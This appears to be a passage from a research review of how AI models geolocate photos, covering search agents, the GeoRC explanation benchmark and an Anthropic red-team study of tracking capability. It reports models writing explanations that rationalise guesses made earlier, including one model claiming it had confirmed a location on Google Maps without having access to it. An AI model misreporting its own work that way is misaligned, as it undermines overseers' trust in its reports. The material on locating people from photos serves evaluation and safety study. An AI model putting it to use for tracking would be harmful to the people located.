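A case from REVERSE shows more directly how a model's judgement of search results can matter. The untrained Qwen model and the trained agent received the same image search results for a photo of a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York, and the results clearly identified the park. The untrained model rejected them because the buildings looked like Chicago, and a second search led it further astray. The trained agent accepted the results and found the park.

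Training the agent to judge its search results may have helped more generally. When Li, Jia and colleagues removed the reward for telling useful results from irrelevant ones, accuracy at 25 km fell from 45.4% to 43.6%. Removing the reward for selecting the right part of the image left accuracy at 45.4%. The 1.8-point drop is small enough to be chance, but the comparison is no evidence that choosing a better crop was the main difficulty.

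Search can also give an agent false confidence. In one SpotAgent example, the agent had to locate a photo of a parade with large animal floats. It assumed the photo was taken at the Disneyland Resort in California and searched for "Disneyland Resort parade animals". The results confirmed that the resort had such parades, and the agent gave the resort's coordinates. The guess was right, but because the query already named the resort, the search couldn't rule out Disneyland Paris, which the original Qwen model had chosen.

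Ji and colleagues tested another way to compare candidates, running their trained agent four times on each photo and having a larger model choose the best-supported answer. This raised the share of photos placed within 500 m from 41.5% to 45.0% for easy photos and from 12.3% to 14.9% for hard ones. Comparing the answers probably helped, but each run made its own map lookups, so the final choice also drew on more retrieved evidence.

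### Zoom compared with retrieval

Wang and colleagues compared GeoVista with three open models that other researchers had trained to work on images as they reason, and gave all of them the same zoom and search tools. DeepEyes named the right city for 30.6% of GeoBench images, Thyme for 30.2% and Mini-o3 for 11.3%. The original Qwen model scored 32.6%, so learning to zoom for other tasks didn't make these models better at geolocation. However, they hadn't learned to use this search tool, which may have lowered their scores.

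Retrieval can help without any zoom tool. In *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, Gemini 3.0 Flash checks its guesses using web searches and geographic databases. The model has no special training in using these tools, so its score without them isn't lowered by the loss of tools it was trained to rely on. At 25 km, the checking procedure added 18.1 points on a set of Chinese scenes, 5.2 on photos from places where people had checked in online, and 1.1 on Im2GPS3k. The procedure also makes the model reconsider its first guesses, so the gains reflect both retrieval and deliberation.

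Most of the trained agents' measurable gain at street level seems to come from retrieval. Map tools and image search produced large improvements, while zoom alone produced small or uncertain ones. Some of the retrieval gains probably depend on finding a listed business or a copy of the photo, so they may be smaller on private photos of ordinary streets.

Zoom may still matter more for large phone photos than it did in these tests. GeoVista receives a 1,600 × 1,200 pixel photo without shrinking it, so its crops restore no lost detail, whereas o3's crops from larger phone photos do. A successful search can also depend on a crop for its query. SpotAgent zoomed in on a football crowd, noticed an amber-and-black kit and used it to search for the match. The search identified a 2007 game between Wrexham and Boston United, which led the agent to the stadium.

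## GeoRC: whether written reasoning accounts for the guess

When a model locates a photo, it usually lists cues and gives a conclusion that seems to follow from them. If this text described how the model reached its guess, it would show how much deliberation contributed. Nearly all the DoxBench outputs that people checked discussed cues, but that doesn't show that the cues led to the guesses. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) examined the cues more closely by comparing models' explanations with those of some of the world's best GeoGuessr players.

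### How the experts wrote their chains

Three players wrote the expert reasoning chains for 500 Street View scenes from GeoGuessr maps. Radu Casapu was the 2025 world champion, and Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam rank in the top 0.01% of players. All three described the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves, for a total of 800 chains. A typical point names a visible feature and the places where it occurs, such as short bollards with a black cap, found in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries. The experts cited infrastructure most often, followed by vegetation, and cited writing much less.

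The models received the same scenes, without tools, and a prompt to name a country and a city and explain the evidence in detail. GeoRC therefore scores the explanation a model writes for a reader, not the hidden thinking that a model such as GPT-5 does first.

An automated judge compares each point in the model's explanation with the whole expert chain and gives it a score from 0 to 100. The average is the precision. The judge then compares each of the expert's points with the model's explanation, which gives the recall. The two combine into

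F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is low if either is low. The judge is a small language model that reads both texts but doesn't see the photo. A genuine cue that the expert left out therefore scores as badly as an invented one.

To check the judge, the experts graded 225 pairs of chains. The judge's scores differed from theirs by about 12 points on average, with a correlation of 0.69. The experts agreed more closely with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). A judge that was also given the photo did worse, with a correlation of 0.50. An error of 12 points makes the score for any one scene unreliable. Averaging over hundreds of scenes cancels most random error, but not any bias against a particular style of writing.

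### Good guesses with weaker evidence

The table gives most of the main results. The experts' scores come from comparing their chains with one another's. The last row is a baseline in which a language model was given the true country and city, but not the photo, and made up a chain.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
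| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 35.6 | 25.2 | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Chain invented without the photo | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country slightly more often than the weakest of the three experts, but less often than the other two. Its F1 score was 13 points below the experts' average, a gap too large to be due to chance with so many scenes.

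The small open models scored only 4 to 11 points above the invented chains, and their precision was lower. But they named the right country for 58% to 69% of the scenes, so they must have picked up a good deal of information from the photos that their explanations left out. Talreja and colleagues instead take the small gap and lower precision to mean that these models get very little information from the photo.

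GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 show a similar mismatch. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, had the highest F1 score of any model, but GPT-5 named the right country for 53 more of the 500 scenes, a difference of more than four standard errors. GPT-5's better country guesses could come from reasoning, vision or world knowledge, but its explanations were no more like an expert's than GPT-4.1's were.

### A roadside scene in the Philippines

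One example in Talreja and colleagues' paper shows a provincial road in the Philippines. The expert and the model both named the right country, but a human grader gave the model's explanation an F1 score of only 38. The table compares the expert's reasoning chain with the model's.

| Evidence | Expert | Model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball hoop | Very common in the Philippines | A very strong clue to the Philippines | Valid |
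| Palms and bamboo | Common in most of the country | The same, plus possible mango trees | Valid, but the mango trees are unconfirmed |
| Concrete blocks | Common, but no help with the region | A common local building material | Valid |
| Road lines | White dashes with a solid yellow-orange line | A yellow centre line | Partly missed |
| Electricity pole | American style, with a raised middle insulator | Concrete, to withstand typhoons | Distinctive detail missed |
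| Road surface | Concrete sections | – | Missed |
| Flat ground | Suggests the island of Luzon | – | Missed |
| Motorcyclists | – | Their features and their type of motorcycle | Unconfirmed |

The expert uses cues to rule out countries. A road made of concrete sections suggests Thailand or the Philippines, and the pattern of road lines occurs in the Philippines, Argentina and Uruguay. Only the Philippines is on both lists. The model already names the Philippines in its point about the basketball hoop, and in most of its other points it says that something is common there. Concrete poles and yellow centre lines are common in many other countries, so they could hardly have singled out the Philippines.

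Nothing in the model's explanation is clearly invented. The motorcyclists may well be in the photo, since the expert had no reason to list everything. Explanations for other scenes do contain inventions. For a scene in India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant factory as a particular sugar plant in Egypt. For one in Ukraine, it claimed to have read part of a city's name in blurry Cyrillic letters on a bus stop and confirmed the exact spot on Google Maps. It got the country right, but it had no access to Google Maps, so at least the claim about confirming the spot is false.

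### Recognising the place first

Talreja and colleagues suggest that the models reach a conclusion first and then rationalise it. Co-author James Hays put this more strongly in an interview with Georgia Tech (2026). He believes that a model implicitly recognises a scene as, say, Italy, and then goes "hunting for evidence to support that".

He argues that the guess comes before the invented cues, because those cues are so often consistent with a correct guess. Suppose a model mentions an Italian road sign that isn't in the photo, and the photo is from Italy. If models invented signs first and then drew conclusions from them, the signs would usually lead to the wrong country. An invented sign in the right language suggests that the model already had Italy in mind. This is a good argument if such cases are common, but Talreja and colleagues don't count them. The Egyptian factory example fits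 the opposite order just as well, because misidentifying the building could have caused the wrong guess.

The order of the text is stronger evidence for some models than for others. Each word a language model writes can depend only on what came before it. GPT-4.1 has no hidden chain of thought, so cues it writes after naming a country can't have produced that guess. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate hidden reasoning before the explanation, and may have compared several countries there and then put their choice first, especially since the prompt required the location before the evidence.

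A model that recognizes a location quickly may still be using visual cues. It may respond to the shape of a pole before it writes anything and then fail to mention the pole. Better perception of fine detail could therefore improve its guesses without improving its explanations.

Human experts may not reason in the order they write either. Under the instructions, they had to follow their actual thought process, but also replace phrases such as "the grass reminds me of X" with "the grass is typical of X". This makes a reasoning chain easier to check but hides any point where the expert relied on simple recognition. Casapu told Georgia Tech that writing the chains helped him see why he makes his guesses, which suggests that he had not always known.

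### Other reasons for a low score

A model can disagree with an expert and still have good reasons. The experts scored only 57 against one another, although they nearly always named the right country. They also used cues that a model would be unlikely to mention, such as the camera quality or the car that took the Street View images. These cues accounted for about 8% of the category labels on the experts' points. The experts sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have.

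Most of the gap between experts and the leading models is in recall. Gemini 3 Pro's precision was 3 points below the experts', but its recall was 27 points lower. Its cues matched an expert's nearly as often as another expert's would have, but it missed much more of what the experts noticed.

Talreja and colleagues think this is partly because models lose small details when they process an image. They point to snow poles, faint road lines and distant signs that the experts mentioned and the models did not. They also gave Gemma 3 two scenes at full size (2,880 × 1,546 pixels) and again at 256 × 256. At the smaller size, its guess changed from North Dakota to Ukraine for one scene and from Vermont to England for the other. Its explanation for the second scene mentioned a stop sign at full size and a red bollard instead at the smaller size. This fits the idea that small details matter, but shrinking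 an image that much could also damage the general look of a scene, and two examples can't separate these effects.

The scoring method also counts every point equally, so a model that gives two excellent cues and six bland ones could score 25% for precision, while the two cues alone would score 100%. The judge must give zero when the expert's chain contains no evidence of the same type. Talreja and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and F1 score within any one model's explanations, but a style that a model uses throughout could still lower its scores.

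Some scores changed considerably when the scoring changed. In another version of the paper, Talreja and colleagues report the same country accuracies but a precision of 61.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, above the experts' 53.2, and 38.2 instead of 23.6 for Gemma 3. Recall is lower for the models than for the experts in both versions, so the finding that the models miss evidence is more reliable than any finding about how much of the evidence they cite is bad.

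*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats agreement with the GeoRC experts as a measure of "reasoning faithfulness" and reports a recall of 63.2 for its own system, GeoSkill, which draws on a library of geographical rules. That is close to the experts' recall. However, agreement shows only that an explanation is sensible, while faithfulness requires that the stated reasons influenced the guess. A system can learn to list the cues an expert would list without using them to choose a location.

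A chain of thought can improve a guess even if it explains the guess poorly. For example, listing several tropical countries might lead a model to the right one, even if every cue it gives for them is vague. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* reports that prompting a model to work through landmarks, surroundings and spatial relationships step by step improves accuracy. On DoxBench, a step-by-step prompt also seemed to help GPT-4.1. GeoRC can't rule out such a benefit because it doesn't compare a model's guesses with and without a chain of thought.

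### Changing the chain to see if the guess changes

A more direct test would stop the chain of thought early and require an answer. Suppose two complete runs of a model agree on 92 of 100 photos. If the answers it gives before any reasoning match its usual final answers on 90, the chain hardly changes the guess. If they match on only 60, the chain does change it, and comparing both sets of answers with the true locations shows whether it helps. Stopping at several later points would show when the guess settles. The Claude results on DoxBench, with thinking off and on, are a crude version of this test, but refusals obscured the effect.

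Another test would alter one cue in the chain. In the Philippine scene, the experimenter could change the chain's description of the road lines to a pattern used in Thailand and leave the photo unchanged. The altered chain shouldn't name a country, because the model might copy it. If the guess moved to Thailand, the model was using the chain's description of the lines.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses a similar design for navigation. It replaces the model's thinking with a fixed text that describes a right-turn exit sign and ends with a decision to turn right, whatever the camera shows. Everything else stays the same, so any change in the model's decision must come from the text. But the text contains the decision as well as the cue, so the design can't distinguish reasoning from copying. *VBVR-Pro* (2026), which tests visual reasoning in models that produce intermediate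 images, either removes the intermediate text or contradicts it, for example by changing "left" to "right". Both changes made results moderately worse, but removing or corrupting the intermediate images did more harm. In those models, the text seems to have had some influence on the result without being its main basis.

Nobody appears to have published either test for geolocation. The closest studies change something else or only observe the output. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) concludes from a few examples that the chain of thought is not consistently tied to the answer. In one, Gemini wrote that a scene in Africa had no signs or number plates to narrow it down, but still answered correctly. In another, Llama listed features typical of California and chose Santa Barbara instead of Los Angeles. The second example is weak evidence, because those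 features could have led the model to California without helping it choose a city.

*GeoContext* (2026) adds a location hint to the user's message and measures how the answer changes. The five models repeated a distant hint about as often as a nearby one. When the photo was unreadable, the median error equalled the distance between the hint and the true location, so the models were relying on the hint. When the photo was readable, it also influenced the answer. Text can therefore override a guess when the photo provides little evidence, but a model may treat a user's hint differently from its own reasoning. A structured checklist of evidence did not improve the answers, whether or not the photo was readable. Piper's long prompt similarly failed to help o3.

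Comparing a model's first guess with its last is easier, because it doesn't require access to the reasoning chain. *GeoAgent* (2026) records guesses as a model takes up to eight steps through Street View. Guesses that ended up correct had improved considerably along the way for most models, while those that ended up wrong had changed little. *GeoAgent* concludes that further steps rarely correct a wrong first guess and suggests confirmation bias as an explanation.

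Grouping guesses by whether the final one was right can't establish this. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 places right at first and later corrects 20 of its 40 mistakes. In the group of 80 places it finally gets right, the number of correct guesses rises from 60 to 80. In the group of 20 it finally gets wrong, the number stays at zero, so the model appears never to recover from a mistake, although it corrected half of them. Grouping by the first guess would avoid this problem. As with WanderBench, the new images also make it hard to attribute any improvement to longer reasoning.

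Individual cases differ on whether further reasoning changes the guess. o3 kept its first choice for Willison's photo after cropping the image 25 times, but GLM-4.5V abandoned the correct answer, Dalian, as it kept reasoning, a failure that Qian and colleagues call overthinking.

Zoom needs its own version of the test. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) gives the model random crops, as *VisualNeedle* does, but measures how strongly the model prefers each possible answer at that moment. This can detect a shift too small to change the final answer. It also avoids a problem with replaying a finished chain, in which later thoughts may already mention what the original crop showed. For example, if the text contains the name on a street sign, the model can still use that name after the picture of the sign is removed.

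For geolocation, all of these tests should measure the distance between the guess and the true location as well as whether the country is correct, because the reasoning chain may matter more for finding the right street than for identifying the country. GeoRC reports accuracy only at country level.

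## Anthropic's 6,000-photo test without tools

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published a test on 10 September 2026 that used far more photos than GeoRC and measured how far each guess was from the true location. None of the models could zoom or search, yet two did far better than the rest. Anthropic thinks this is because those two have more knowledge of the world and better vision. Other results in the study support this explanation, but no experiment isolates either cause.

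### The photos and the results

The photo test is part of Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a study of how much models could help someone track people or build weapons.

The team took its photos from YFCC100M, a large collection of Flickr images. It kept photos with a permissive licence and precise coordinates, and removed images that nobody could place, such as drawings and extreme close-ups. It sampled by continent, which can stop Europe and North America from dominating the results. Each model received one still image at a time, without metadata or tools such as reverse image search.

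| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With 6,000 photos, each model's share of photos located within 1 km has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The gap between the two Mythos models could be due to chance, but Mythos 5's lead of 5.1 points over Opus 5 is about seven times the standard error of the difference.

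Opus 5's median error is nearly four times that of Mythos 5, but the difference is probably smaller than that ratio suggests. Haas and colleagues also built PIGEOTTO, a version of PIGEON for single photos of any kind, and tested it on two sets of Flickr photos. On both, about 17% of its guesses were off by 25 to 200 km. If the errors in Anthropic's test are spread over that range in a similar way, only about 11% of guesses fall between the two models' medians of 47 and 181 km. Improving roughly one guess in nine would then bring Opus 5's median down to Mythos 5's.

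The Flickr photos were public and could have been in the models' training data, so Anthropic also tested the models on photos from after that data ended. It reports a similar distribution of results, which makes it unlikely that the models were mostly remembering the exact photos.

### Equal medians, different accuracy at close range

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 both have a median error of about 385 km, but Kimi K3 placed about 17% of photos within 1 km, compared with about 10% for Sonnet 5. Kimi K3's share within 1 km is only 1.3 percentage points below that of Opus 5, whose median error is less than half as large.

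PIGEOTTO shows the same effect more strongly. Its median error was 383 km on YFCC4k, which contains Flickr photos, and 415 km on GWS15k, which contains Street View images. But it placed 10.4% of the Flickr photos within 1 km and only 0.7% of the Street View images. The likely reason is that PIGEOTTO always answers with the location of one of its training photos. In the Flickr test sets that Haas and colleagues used, 58% to 77% of locations were within 100 m of a training photo, compared with 8% in GWS15k.

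Very close guesses can therefore depend on knowing specific places, while the median depends more on a general sense of how regions look. Kimi K3 may know more specific places than Sonnet 5 but be worse at judging regions. It may also be better at reading signs. The share of guesses within 1 km can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because a model can place a famous building that closely without reading anything.

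### The comparison with GeoGuessr players

Anthropic had no human results for these photos, so it used figures from the 458 duels that PIGEON played against GeoGuessr players. The median error was 151 km for the Champion Division (the top 0.01% of players), 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. By these figures, both Mythos models beat the champions and Opus 5 is about level with Master players. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 are worse than Master players but much better than Gold players. Anthropic based its claim of near-superhuman ability on this comparison, and Postma and Ramalho later tested that claim on their own photos.

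Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is indirect. The players saw Street View scenes and could turn and move around, which gave them more information than one still image. Using a four-image panorama instead of a single image had more than halved PIGEON's median error.

Other differences made the players' task harder. In a duel, one player's guess starts a countdown for the opponent, who may have only 15 seconds left. The rounds also get harder as the duel goes on. Haas and colleagues attribute PIGEON's larger error in the duels to this increasing difficulty. On its 5,000 test locations, PIGEON's median error was 44 km. This is slightly lower than Mythos 5's 47 km, but it doesn't show that PIGEON is the better system, because the two figures come from different kinds of image. Comparing Mythos 5 with the players has the same problem.

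The photos also differ in content, since Flickr users tend to upload pictures of places worth photographing, while Street View mostly shows ordinary roads. But GeoGuessr experts practise on Street View and use cues, such as camera quality, that wouldn't help them with Flickr photos, so it isn't clear whether the comparison favours the models or the players. Giving expert players a few hundred of the Flickr photos, with no time limit, would settle this.

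### The Stags Head pub

Anthropic says the jump from Opus 5 to the Mythos models "seems to stem from improvements in world knowledge and vision". It gives the example of a photo of a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, South Africa.

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both connected the name with a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 chose Wellington, about 11,300 km from the correct city, Cape Town. Opus 5's reasoning became confused, and it eventually chose Melbourne, Australia, about 10,300 km from Cape Town. Mythos 5 combined the name with other clues in the image and chose Cape Town.

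All three models seem to have read the pub's name, so the ability to read it doesn't explain the difference. Opus 5's switch to Australia suggests that something about the photo or the name didn't fit New Zealand. Deliberation may have helped it rule out New Zealand, but didn't lead it to Cape Town. If Opus 5 didn't know that Cape Town had a Stags Head, comparing pubs in New Zealand and Australia for longer would not have helped, but a web search for the name might have.

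However, the example also fits other explanations. Opus 5 may have deliberated poorly, since a careful reasoner who doubted New Zealand could have gone through the other countries where pubs have English names, including South Africa. Or Mythos 5 may have noticed a small detail, such as a number plate, that Opus 5 missed. Anthropic also chose this photo to illustrate its explanation, so it doesn't show how many of the 6,000 photos are like it.

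### Opus 5 leads on engineering but not on photos

The same study includes tests of other skills, and the models rank differently on them. In one, a model used a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users to work out where they lived, and could search the web. In another, a model wrote software to steer a simulated drone to a vehicle, and could revise the software after each launch. The last column gives the share of 540 launches that hit the target.

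| Model | Photos, median error | Posts, median error | Drone launches on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 20.1 km | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 20.9 km | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26.4 km | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 0.7% |

Anthropic attributes Opus 5's lead in the drone test partly to how it worked. It changed about 9% of its code between launches, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview, and it was the only model that wrote a small simulation to check its software before using up a launch. These are good general problem-solving habits, but Opus 5's median error in locating photos was about four to five times that of the Mythos models. This suggests that general problem-solving is not the main thing that makes a model good at locating photos.

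This is evidence against general problem-solving as the cause of the gap, but the contrast depends on one model, Opus 5. Without it, the photo and drone rankings largely agree, with the two Mythos models well ahead of Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5. Writing flight software is also quite different from locating a photo by clues such as bollards and trees, so Opus 5 could be better at the first and worse at the second, even if both involve long reasoning.

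The contrast also concerns the difference between models, not how much reasoning helps each one. If reasoning halved every model's error, then without it Opus 5 would have a median error of 362 km and Mythos 5 one of 94 km, but the ratio between them would be the same. Reasoning could therefore help both models a great deal without explaining why one beats the other.

The results for Twitter posts fit Anthropic's explanation better. That task involves no images, and a model can look up a place it doesn't know, so better vision shouldn't help and extra world knowledge should help less. Opus 5's median error was only 4% larger than Mythos 5's on the posts, but nearly four times as large on photos. However, all the models' scores are closer together on the Twitter test. Many posts may reveal only a metropolitan area, in which case even a much better model couldn't reduce the error far below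 20 km.

### How much reasoning and how many refusals

Anthropic's main text doesn't give a reasoning setting for the photo test. It mentions reasoning settings only when introducing the drone tests, which Anthropic ran at high settings. Opus 5 evidently reasoned about the pub before it answered, so reasoning wasn't switched off for that photo, but the models may have reasoned for very different lengths of time. If the Mythos models wrote much longer chains of thought, that could explain part of their lead. There is no published run of the photo test with reasoning off, or of one model at several levels of effort.

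Refusals could also affect the results, since earlier Claude models often declined photos on DoxBench. The chart for the Twitter test, Anthropic's *GeoText User Geolocation*, has a note that users whom a model declined or failed to place count as misses. The chart for the photo test, Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, has no such note.

If missing answers count as misses and Opus 5 was as accurate as Mythos 5 whenever it answered, it would have had to decline about 22% of the photos for its share within 1 km to fall from 23.1% to 18.0%. Its median error would also have risen, to about the 64th percentile of its errors on the photos it answered. Nothing in the study suggests that Opus 5 declined that many, but an answer rate for each model would rule it out.

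### Separating world knowledge from vision

PIGEOTTO's results suggest that world knowledge may be important. Like PIGEON, it has no chain of thought, yet its results on YFCC4k (383 km and 10.4% within 1 km) are almost the same as Sonnet 5's on Anthropic's photos. This doesn't show that the two systems are equally good, because the photo sets differ and Anthropic's filtering probably made its set easier.

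There is less evidence about vision. For Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, a journalist tested Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model very similar to Mythos 5. Fable 5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models of the previous year couldn't, though its geometric reasoning was still at about the level of a young child. So the vision of Mythos-class models has probably improved since 2025. But the journalist didn't compare Fable 5 with Opus 5 or test it on locating photos. A model that is poor at geometry can still read a distant sign or recognise a style of roof.

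An experimenter could separate the two by replacing the photos with written descriptions. People would describe everything visible in a few hundred photos, including all legible text, and every model would receive the same descriptions. If Mythos 5 still beat Opus 5 by as much as before, its advantage would come from its knowledge or reasoning. If the gap disappeared, better vision would be the more likely cause, although descriptions leave out details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact colour of the soil. Running the same descriptions with reasoning on and off would then help separate knowledge from reasoning.
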